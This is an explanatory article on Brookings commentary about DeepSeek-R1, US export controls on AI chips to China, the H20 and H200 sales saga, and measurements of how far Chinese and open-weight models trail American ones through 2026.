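# Brookings commentary on DeepSeek and China's 2025 frontier AI advances

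## DeepSeek-R1, the US chip rules and the Brookings authors

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou, China, that grew out of a hedge fund. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out its working at length before answering. R1 came close to the best American models on tests of mathematics, coding and science, and anyone could download it for free. DeepSeek had also reported very low training costs. A week after the release, American technology shares fell sharply. Scholars at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, began publishing on the episode within days, and in September 2026 they were still writing about the US-China rivalry it had exposed.

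The Brookings authors return to three disputes. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and R1 raised the question of whether these export controls hold Chinese developers back or lead them to do more with less. R1 also cast doubt on estimates of the capability gap, which is how far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones. Finally, R1 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone may download, run and modify its trained parameters. This put pressure on American companies that mostly sell access to closed models, and on the officials who decide how to regulate and support them.

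### V3 and R1

DeepSeek released R1's predecessor, V3, in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes V3 as a general language model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words). On standard tests, it performed about as well as two of the leading closed models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Much of its network consists of small sub-networks called experts. For each token, a routing step scores the experts and activates only the few that fit best. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (about 5.5%) on any one token, so the computation it needs is closer to that of a far smaller model.

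*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3's base model. DeepSeek first built a trial version, R1-Zero, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without examples of good reasoning. The model attempted problems with checkable answers, and simple rules rewarded it for correct results and for laying out its working in the required format. It made 16 attempts at each question, and the training strengthened those that scored above the group's average, so DeepSeek did not need to train a second model to judge the first. During training, R1-Zero's score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

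R1-Zero's writing was also hard to read and switched between English and Chinese in the middle of an argument, so the researchers began R1's training with a few thousand readable examples. They then used reinforcement learning, fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 selected samples, and used reinforcement learning again to reward helpfulness and harmlessness as well as correct answers.

DeepSeek compared R1 with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. R1 scored 71.5% to o1's 75.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, and 65.9% to o1's 63.4% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. It did much worse than o1 on SimpleQA, which tests recall of obscure facts, scoring 30.1% to o1's 47.0%. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, so small differences between the scores are weak evidence that one model is better.

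Press reports in January 2025 suggested that people at OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one and can save a developer a good deal of work. DeepSeek's researchers denied this when they submitted the R1 paper to the journal Nature. According to Elizabeth Gibney's September 2025 article in Scientific American, *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, they said that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, though its base model had absorbed whatever AI-written text was already on the web. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who refereed the paper, told Gibney that he could not be completely sure, but that other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work suggested the training method was good enough without OpenAI's help.

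### What the $5.6 million paid for

The Nasdaq fell by more than 3% on 27 January 2025, as John Villasenor noted two days later in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025). American AI companies had been spending on the assumption that the most advanced models need enormous computing power to train and run. Reuters attributed the sell-off to fear that cheaper Chinese systems would threaten the dominance of AI leaders such as Nvidia, the main supplier of high-performance AI chips, in a report carried by CTV News in September 2025.

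The best-known number behind that fear, $5.6 million, had by then been public for a month. It comes from the V3 report, in which DeepSeek's engineers multiplied the hours its chips had spent training V3 by $2, an assumed hourly rental price for one Nvidia H800 chip. Training on each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, or 3.7 days on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips. The full 14.8 trillion took 2.664 million chip-hours, a little under two months, and two shorter stages brought the total to 2.788 million.

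| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training run | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3: fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $0.202 million |
| R1: making the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
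| R1: training | 41,000 | $0.082 million |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$0.294 million** |

DeepSeek did not publish R1's cost figures until September 2025, in the Nature version of the paper. The $5.6 million quoted as R1's cost in January was the cost of V3, a different model. R1 was built on V3's base model, so its $294,000 cost is in addition to the $5.6 million.

The $5.6 million figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data, as the engineers wrote in the V3 report. It also excludes salaries and, because it prices the work by hourly rent, the cost of buying a cluster of 2,048 chips. Outside estimates of V3's full cost run from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

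American figures are no easier to use. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training its foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million, but the company gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell whether his figure covers the same costs as DeepSeek's. The $5.6 million figure is decent evidence that V3's final training run was cheap, but poor evidence of what a newcomer would have to spend to match DeepSeek.

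### The chip rules up to May 2025

The H800 exists because of US export controls. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs those controls, put new limits on sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The limits covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. One of the criteria was interconnect speed, the rate at which chips pass data to each other. This matters in training because a large model is spread over hundreds or thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results.

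Nvidia responded by making versions of both chips for Chinese customers with that link slowed from 600 gigabytes a second to 400. Karen Sutter gives these figures in *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress. The slowed H100, called the H800, fell below the threshold, so Nvidia could sell it in China. Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describe such designs as legal.

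BIS concluded that chips of this kind could train AI models nearly as well as the originals. In October 2023 it announced that, from 16 November, it would replace interconnect speed as a criterion with measures that include a chip's total performance and its performance density, roughly its computing power per unit of area. A slower interconnect no longer exempted a chip, so the H800 came under export controls. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for China, the H20. The US government changed its policy on the H20 more than once in 2025.

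Nvidia confirmed that it had delivered DeepSeek's H800s before the restrictions took effect, The Decoder reported. The H800 was limited by slow links between chips, and V3's engineers put great effort into working around this. They scheduled the training so that chips kept calculating while data was in transit, and reported that this eliminated nearly all of the waiting.

Accounts differ on whether DeepSeek used only H800s. US officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek also had "large volumes" of H100s, obtained after the controls began. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In the Nature paper, DeepSeek acknowledged for the first time that it also owned A100s, and said it had used them for preparatory experiments with a smaller model.

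BIS tightened the controls again in December 2024, adding the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips depend on. Then, on 15 January 2025, five days before R1 came out and in the last week of the Biden administration, it issued the AI diffusion rule, which extended chip licensing to most of the world. Villasenor took the rule apart a week later in Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025). It sorted countries into tiers:

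- The United States and 18 partners, among them Japan, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, could receive chips largely without restriction.
- About 150 countries, India and Brazil included, faced caps. An approved company from the top tier could place at most 25% of its total AI computing power outside top-tier countries, and at most 7% in any one country there.
- About two dozen countries, China and Russia among them, stayed under the existing near-total ban.

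Villasenor expected the caps to favour a few large markets, since three countries at 7% each would use up 21 of the 25 percentage points. The rule affected China mostly indirectly. BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting access to American chips through third countries, including by renting them over the cloud.

The Trump administration announced the repeal of the AI diffusion rule on 13 May 2025, two days before the public comment period ended. The repeal did not cover the 2022 and 2023 controls on direct sales to China.

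### The authors and their texts

The China specialists come from Brookings' John L. Thornton China Center. Ryan Hass directs the center, holds a chair in Taiwan studies and served in the Obama administration. Kyle Chan, a fellow there, is its resident expert on Chinese technology, and Patricia M. Kim works on Chinese foreign policy and US-China relations. R. David Edelman is a nonresident senior fellow at Brookings who runs a project on technology, the economy and national security at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He was the Obama administration's chief cyber diplomat and later worked on technology at the National Economic Council.

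The others work on technology policy or defence. Villasenor, a nonresident senior fellow, teaches engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, and wrote most of the Brookings pieces on chips discussed here. Reason magazine quoted him as a critic of the AI diffusion rule. Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission under Obama and writes on competition and the regulation of large technology companies. Elham Tabassi came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, where she led work on a widely used framework for managing AI risk. Nicol Turner Lee, who has directed Brookings' Center for Technology Innovation, writes on technology and public policy. Melanie W. Sisson, of the Foreign Policy programme, studies defence strategy and the military uses of new technology.

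Their main texts, in order of date:

- **23 January 2025.** Villasenor's attack on the AI diffusion rule, written before the market fall.
- **29 January 2025.** Villasenor's *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips*.
- **30 January 2025.** Wheeler's *DeepSeek is not a good reason for Big Tech to become more powerful*, first in TIME and on the Brookings site from 11 February.
- **Mid-2025.** Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, a collection of short essays by Edelman, Hass, Kim, Sisson, Tabassi, Turner Lee and others. Tabassi mentions the May repeal of the AI diffusion rule, and another contributor looks ahead to "this summer".
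- **15 August 2025.** Villasenor's *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire*.
- **2026.** *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, which compares the two countries' models, spending and access to chips.
- **23 June 2026.** Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), a podcast with Hass, Chan and Edelman.
- **21 September 2026.** *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?*, by Chan, Tabassi and Thomas Wright.

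Brookings attaches a notice to its commentaries that each one "represents the sole views of its author(s)", so none of these is a statement of Brookings policy. In the mid-2025 collection, for example, Kim writes of a high-stakes race between the two countries, while Hass, the director of the same center, argues against thinking of it as a race.

Brookings also takes money from companies with a stake in the outcome. It disclosed under Villasenor's article of 29 January that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft are general, unrestricted donors, and it listed Google, Meta and Microsoft under Wheeler's. Both times it added that donations had not influenced the findings. All four companies buy AI chips in huge quantities, and Villasenor's call for domestic investment and an "innovation-friendly" regulatory climate would suit them. Wheeler, however, accuses Google and Meta by name of anticompetitive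 conduct and asks for tougher antitrust enforcement, which would not suit the companies. Neither disclosure lists Nvidia, which has the most direct interest in selling chips to China.

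## Did export controls slow China or speed it up?

In a Brookings commentary on 29 January 2025, nine days after R1 came out, Villasenor argued that US limits on advanced chips may be speeding up the AI progress Washington wanted to slow. Several colleagues later took up parts of his argument. The US government then tested one part of it by twice reopening the Chinese market to Nvidia chips, first the H20 and then the H200, but for months Beijing would not let its companies buy either.

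### Villasenor's three pieces

Villasenor started with two weaknesses that the export controls already had before R1. Smugglers run a robust black market in restricted chips, and Chinese firms can use chips in other countries' data centres over the internet without owning them. A government could at least try to fix both problems with better enforcement.

Villasenor thought R1 had exposed a more fundamental weakness: "Scarcity fosters innovation." American companies could buy enormous numbers of chips and felt little pressure to use them efficiently. DeepSeek's engineers knew they could not win by using more chips, so they worked on cheaper ways to train. Villasenor was sure that other Chinese companies were doing the same. He also considered it inevitable that China would one day make its own leading-edge chips, which would give it plentiful computing power in addition to the efficient methods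 it had developed under scarcity. If he is right, stricter enforcement only adds to the pressure to innovate.

He made this conditional on DeepSeek's cost claims being accurate, and mentioned unsubstantiated suggestions that the company had more computing power than it admitted. The claim that V3's final training run was cheap has held up fairly well. It is less clear that DeepSeek was short of chips. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from CSIS, another Washington think tank, says that DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, when only four other companies in China had as many. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous sources, later said the group had about 50,000 of Nvidia's newer Hopper chips, which include the H100, H800 and H20. DeepSeek had few chips compared with OpenAI or Google,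 but far more than most start-ups.

Villasenor's other two pieces are about customers outside the United States. In his 23 January Brookings commentary on the AI diffusion rule, he argued that countries facing caps would build supply chains beyond the reach of US law, and he named Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates as capable of doing so. He also argued that American chipmakers would lose sales that pay for their next generation of chips.

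In August he turned to Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that is Nvidia's main rival in China. Huawei sells phones and other devices across Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. Villasenor wrote for Brookings that he expects AI computing to be split increasingly between such devices and data centres, which would give a country full of Huawei devices a reason to use Huawei chips in its data centres too. He does not think this matters much while American chips are clearly better. But if Huawei's chips come close, buyers may choose all-Huawei systems, and a chip shortage in China caused by US export controls helps Huawei catch up sooner by sending it customers and investment. He would therefore let Nvidia and its competitor AMD sell China good chips but not their best. The weakest part of the argument is the step from phones to data centres, because Villasenor gives no example of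 a buyer who chose Huawei chips for data centres because of its phones or other devices.

### What a more efficient method changes

Suppose one lab has 100 units of compute and a constrained rival has 10. The rival finds a training method that gets three times as much out of each chip, so its 10 units do the work of 30. Then it publishes the method, as DeepSeek did, and the first lab adopts it.

| Situation | First lab | Rival | Ratio |
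|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 100 | 10 | 10 to 1 |
| Rival keeps the method secret | 100 | 30 | 3.3 to 1 |
| Both use the method | 300 | 30 | 10 to 1 |

The first lab is as far ahead as it was at the start. But if a capability takes 25 of the original units, the rival has now reached it, which it couldn't have done before.

Whether the controls have failed therefore depends on what they are for. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, wanted to keep "as large a lead as possible" over China. A published method does little to reduce that lead, because American labs can use it too. If the aim is to deny China a particular capability, such as one with military uses, every efficiency gain weakens the controls, whoever makes it. Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim report in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) that the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved about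 every eight months for 12 years. At that pace, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would need a little over two years to reach the leader's present level, provided the new methods spread.

The leader will have advanced further by then. CSIS notes that American labs put their savings from cheaper training into larger and better models, which is why they kept building data centres.

Lin and Heim also reject the idea that scarcity improves research. Researchers find good methods by testing many, most of which fail, and a lab with fewer chips can test fewer of them. They argue that if having less compute were an advantage, the poorest start-ups would lead the field. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, called the embargo on high-end chips the company's main constraint.

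This is a good reply to the general claim, but the details of V3 give Villasenor some support. Ben Thompson, an industry analyst whom CSIS cites, pointed out that many of DeepSeek's improvements are ideal for chips with slow links between them, which was the handicap the 2022 rules had produced. Scarcity clearly influenced what DeepSeek invented. We can't tell from one company's history whether it would have invented less with better chips.

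### The H800 gap

RAND and CSIS also object that R1 was not a test of the current controls. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which it could buy only because of a gap in the first rules.

According to CSIS, the gap arose because US officials did not know that Nvidia could alter chips it had already made. They expected the 2022 rules to push Chinese buyers back to the V100, a chip from 2017, and thought Nvidia would need years to design a new one. But each chip has tiny electrical fuses, which Nvidia can blow to switch off defective parts. Nvidia used them to slow the A100's links to a legal speed, and it made the H800 with some minor re-engineering. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not act until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China in the year after the first rules exceeded $9 billion, although not all of that was for AI chips.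 The legal versions were so close to the originals that few buyers had reason to smuggle on a large scale. Smuggling, the first weakness on Villasenor's list, was therefore a minor one while DeepSeek could buy H800s.

Lin and Heim argue that if the first rules had worked, DeepSeek would have had to train on H20s, which compute 6.7 times more slowly than the H100. In the example above, that cuts the rival's 10 units to about 1.5, and the new method raises this only to 4.5, still less than the rival started with. The H20's fast memory makes it better for running finished models than this comparison suggests, which is why the RAND researchers wanted Washington to restrict it too.

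Lin and Heim's objection that the controls needed time was strong in early 2025, but by 2026 the tighter rules had been in force for more than two years. Chinese labs were still close behind American ones, and some had moved to Chinese hardware. The tighter rules have not stopped Chinese developers, but they may still have slowed them.

### Sisson, Hass and Chan

In the mid-2025 Brookings collection, Sisson calls R1 a warning that obstructing China's technology sector can achieve only so much. She adds that new restrictions will not repeat the shock of October 2022 and will have less effect, because China has taken American hostility into account and adjusted to the controls. She would put the effort into making the United States stronger. Her argument doesn't depend on the controls having helped China, so the H800 gap weakens it less than it weakens Villasenor's.

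Hass goes further, writing in the same collection that the controls did not throttle China's progress and, if anything, sped it up by setting off a national campaign for self-reliance. He accepts his critics' point that China wanted self-reliance long before 2022, and claims only that the campaign has since grown in scale and speed. He also argues that Washington lost leverage over Beijing. As long as Chinese companies depended on American chips, Washington could threaten to cut them off if Beijing attacked Taiwan, but it has now used up that threat in peacetime. How much leverage it lost depends on how long the dependence would have lasted, and Hass's concession suggests that Beijing was already trying to end it.

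In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, which Brookings published, Chan said that the controls have slowed China's AI in the near term by making large-scale compute harder to get. Chinese labs have kept close anyway, which he attributes to efficient methods, smuggling, rented chips abroad and distillation, among other things. Over the medium and long term, he thinks the controls may speed up China's chipmaking. He traces that effort back to the 1990s and says it accelerated sharply because of the first Trump administration's restrictions on Huawei and on sales of chipmaking machines, and Biden's controls of 2022 and 2023.

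Chan's figures show both effects. Before 2023, Nvidia had 90% or more of China's AI chip market. In 2025, Chinese chips made up nearly 41% of it, according to the market researcher IDC, and about half of those came from Huawei. Yet Chinese factories cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, so they make advanced chips in repeated passes on older equipment, which ruins more chips and makes the rest more expensive. Chan expects individual Chinese chips to stay well behind Nvidia's. Huawei compensates by linking many together, which uses more electricity.

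Chan and Villasenor largely agree about chipmaking but disagree about models. Villasenor suggests that scarcity helped Chinese labs, while Chan says it held them back. Chan has the better evidence, including Liang's complaint. Chan would keep the controls but use them selectively, to deny technology to China's military and protect the American lead in frontier models, and would have the United States focus most of its effort at home.

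### The H20 and H200, April 2025 to December 2026

Nvidia earned $12 billion to $15 billion from sales of its H20 chip to China in 2024, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). After DeepSeek released R1, Chinese technology companies rushed to buy more H20s to run DeepSeek's models. In April 2025 the Commerce Department blocked the sales, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. In July, after its chief executive Jensen Huang met Trump, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to license the sales.

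This was close to what Villasenor recommended in August. But Chinese authorities told companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making it. *Back to the Future*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, had pointed to the difficulty: the Biden controls had "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance, and an offer of American chips did not fit that drive.

Trump tried again in December 2025 with the H200, which is more powerful than the H20 but weaker than Nvidia's Blackwell chips. *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China* (Kozlowskyj, 2026) reports that on 13 January 2026 BIS began reviewing such exports case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Nvidia could send China at most half as many H200s as it sold to American customers. According to *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026), the chips had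 to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. The Commerce Department approved about ten Chinese buyers, but none had bought any chips by mid-May 2026.

*Ball game's over*, from 17 June 2026, attributes this mainly to Chinese regulators no longer seeing American chip companies as reliable partners. They had learned from the H20 that Washington might withdraw any chip their companies came to depend on. Industrial policy was another reason. China kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments for years while its own network, UnionPay, caught up, and the writer thinks it will likewise accept weaker AI models now to get better Chinese chips later. Chinese companies could also increasingly do without American chips, since DeepSeek had optimised its newer V4 model to run on Huawei's. The writer concludes that American chipmakers have "exactly zero market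 share" in China with no prospect of recovery, and that they have passed the "point of no return" Chan warned of in 2025.

Three weeks later Beijing partly gave way. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy a limited number of H200s, possibly fewer than 200,000 in all, if they explained why they needed them, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). In *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026), analysts said Beijing wanted to ease a training bottleneck temporarily and still aimed for self-sufficiency. This is evidence against the claim that Chinese labs no longer need American chips.

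Deliveries started slowly. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the quantity so far was "trivial" (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By August ByteDance and Tencent had received some chips. Each company's US licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside mainland China (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

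Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That was about 2% of its reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the shipments had stopped. She did not say why they had stopped or whether they would resume, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

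Washington had issued new export rules the day before, and Huang, who had arranged the H200 deal with Trump, had resigned the previous week. Betz's *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* (2026) reports that he was chief executive again by 1 December and faced questions from Congress about chip exports and other matters. MLex's *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation* reports that the Democrats, who take control of both houses in January 2027, are already investigating Nvidia's sales to China and the government's licensing of them. The halt doesn't prove that China has shut out American chips, because Washington or Nvidia, rather than Beijing, may have ended the shipments.

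### "Zero market share"

The June Brookings piece also gets some history wrong. It dates Biden's first AI chip controls to September 2022, but BIS issued them in October. More seriously, it describes the H20 as the chip that powered DeepSeek's breakthrough. DeepSeek trained R1's base model on H800s, and Chinese companies wanted H20s to run the finished models. Because the H20 was legal under the 2023 rules, this error implies that those rules had failed their first test, when they had not yet been tested.

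"Zero market share" is compatible with the IDC figure that Chan cites because the two cover different periods. IDC's figure, a 41% Chinese share that leaves 59% for foreign suppliers, is for all of 2025, including the months before April when Nvidia could still sell the H20 freely. The June figure describes new sales in mid-2026, when Beijing was letting in neither the H20 nor the H200. It was about right at the time, but the $2.4 billion quarter soon made it out of date. It also excludes the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies already owned and those they rented in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. The writer considers the rentals marginal.

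### If superintelligence is not imminent

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen*, published on 26 February 2026, makes another case for looser controls. Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's website, credits it to M. MacCarthy. Superintelligence here means AI that far surpasses people at all cognitive tasks. MacCarthy argues that a blockade makes sense if superintelligence is a few years away and only the best American chips can produce it, because even a short delay for China could then give the United States a permanent advantage. If superintelligence is not that close, MacCarthy argues, the blockade shuts American companies out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and leaves it to Chinese companies.

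The conditional is reasonable, but it leaves out the possibility that AI improves steadily for years without becoming superintelligent. In that case, more compute would still produce better models, and a lead would still be worth having. Some reasons for controls have nothing to do with superintelligence. Chan wants to keep American technology away from China's military, and Sam Bresnick warns in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026) that Washington may be giving up a long-term technological advantage for short-term calm with Beijing.

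MacCarthy's case for looser controls depends on the premise that AI progress has levelled off. He writes that scaling, the use of ever more data and compute, seems to have reached a limit and now brings only modest gains. But the research group Epoch AI found that the best scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one scale, rose faster over 2024 and 2025 than before.

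The index does not separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods, and it doesn't measure how near superintelligence is. But it showed no plateau in the two years before MacCarthy wrote, and his argument gives a reason to loosen the controls only if there is a plateau. Without one, supporters of H200 sales would have to rely on Villasenor's argument that American chips in China take business from Huawei. Beijing has limited that effect by rationing the chips.

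## How far behind are Chinese models, and is it a race?

In mid-2025 Hass predicted that the United States and China would develop AI "side-by-side" and that neither was likely to gain a decisive edge. In his essay for the Brookings collection, he pointed to China's state funding and to its universities, which produce four times as many science and engineering graduates a year as American ones. He also cited figures showing that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk from 9.3% in 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, and he expected it to stay small.

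### What the 1.7% measures

Hass gives no source, but his numbers match those in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, a yearly survey by a Stanford University institute. The report's numbers come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. In February 2025 the top American model had 1,385 points and the top Chinese model had 1,362, a difference of 23 points, or 1.7% of the lower rating.

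A percentage of such a rating means little because the scale has no natural zero. If the site added 1,000 points to every rating, no model would be better or worse, but the gap would fall from 1.7% to 1.0%. The difference in points is more useful because it predicts how often the higher-rated model wins. If that model leads by d points, its expected share of the votes is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

The gap between American and Chinese models was 103 points in January 2024, according to Voronoi's *Comparing U.S. vs. Chinese AI Model Performance*, which uses Stanford's data. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) reports an American lead of 2.7% in March 2026. The Next Web (2026) gives the underlying ratings as 1,503 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for a model from ByteDance.

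| Date | Gap as a percentage | Gap in points | Expected votes for the better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 9.3% | 103 | 64% |
| February 2025 | 1.7% | 23 | 53% |
| March 2026 | 2.7% | 39 | 56% |

Hass was right that the gap had narrowed a lot, and a year later it was still small. But Arena ratings come from votes by ordinary visitors, and two models that answer everyday questions equally well may differ widely on a hard programming job. Stanford HAI found that at the end of 2024 the American lead was only 0.3 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but 8.1 on MMMU, which has expert-level questions with images. The 2026 edition of its report also cites research suggesting that some models' Arena ratings partly reflect adaptation to the site.

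### The lag in months

A lag in months is how long ago the best American models reached the level that Chinese models have now. For a given gap in capability, the lag depends on how fast the leaders have been improving. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points on its Capabilities Index since January, or four months, which works out at two points a month. If the leaders had been gaining four points a month, the same 8 points would have been a lag of only two months.

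Chan's estimate of China's lag shrank during 2026. In his April testimony, published by Brookings, he said China's top models trailed by "several months or more". In July, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that scored just below the best American ones. On 30 July, in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, Chan (2026) concluded that the gap was much smaller than people had thought. Many had expected China to need months, or more than a year, to match Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, but Chan thought a Chinese equivalent might be "around the corner".

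He was proved right within two months. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, could also build complete attacks by itself. This was five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

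*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) is the most recent general measurement. For each open-weight model, Raschka counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, K3's successor, was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model. Moonshot had been selling access since 23 October, and the initial lag was about 52 days if counted from then.

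Cybersecurity lags are longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported Epoch AI's result for GLM-5.3 in October, a week before K3.1 Pro appeared. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the group's other results.

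| Measured by | Date | Subject | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |

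All of these measure open-weight models, which are a good but imperfect stand-in for Chinese ones. According to Stanford HAI, the top American model led the top Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026, while the top closed model led the top open one by 3.3%. The best Chinese model must therefore have been closed, so measuring open-weight models would have made China look slightly further behind than it was.

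The choice of test also matters. *How far behind are open models?* finds, across 17 benchmarks, that open models trail by eight to ten months on those with private questions but by only four to six on those with public ones. Developers can prepare for public questions, deliberately or not. The same analysis finds that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1, while Raschka puts R1 130 days behind, further than K3 or K3.1 Pro. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, 130 days before R1, on 12 September 2024. So R1 may have shocked people more because it was free and apparently cheap than because it was unusually close to the best American models.

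These figures exclude models that companies have built but not released. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders. Chinese labs may have unreleased models too. About three months is a fair estimate of the general lag between models the public can use, but nobody outside the companies can measure the lag with unreleased models included.

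### Chan's three races

Hass expected Chinese and American labs to advance in parallel towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental task as well as a person. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, from March 2026, Chan thinks most of China's AI industry has other priorities, namely adoption, physical integration and efficiency.

Adoption means getting people and companies to use the models. Chinese developers give most of their leading models away and sell services around them. Chan's best-known example is Airbnb, whose chief executive said its customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

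Chan uses "physical integration" to mean putting AI into phones, cars and robots. ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE have launched a phone whose assistant operates apps on its own, and Chan says in his testimony that the robot maker Unitree built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. China's advantage is in making such machines cheaply and in large numbers. Chan acknowledges that the American companies Waymo and Tesla lead in self-driving technology. Stanford HAI reports that Waymo reached about 450,000 trips a week in 2025, while Baidu's Apollo Go completed 11 million fully driverless rides that year, an average of about 210,000 a week. Robots, wherever they are made, still succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

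Chan's main example of efficiency is DeepSeek's V3.2, which nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 on complex reasoning, probably with far less compute. V3.2 uses sparse attention. A standard language model compares each token with every token before it, so a text of 100,000 tokens requires about 5 billion comparisons. With sparse attention, a quick scoring step selects the earlier tokens that matter most, and the model does the full comparison only with those. If it keeps 2,000 earlier tokens for each new one, the total falls to about 200 million full comparisons, plus the scoring.

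Chinese labs also rely on quantization, which stores a model's parameters as less precise numbers. A trillion parameters take up 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but 500 at 4 bits. The model then needs fewer chips to run, although Chan notes that very low precision can make its answers worse. Moonshot builds quantization into training, so the finished model already works at 4 bits.

Adoption and physical integration are separate contests from the one for the best model, and a country could win either while trailing on every benchmark. Efficiency is harder to separate from that contest, because American labs pursue it too and Chinese labs need it partly to keep up. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Clever engineering is one explanation for how Chinese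 labs stay so close with much less computing power.

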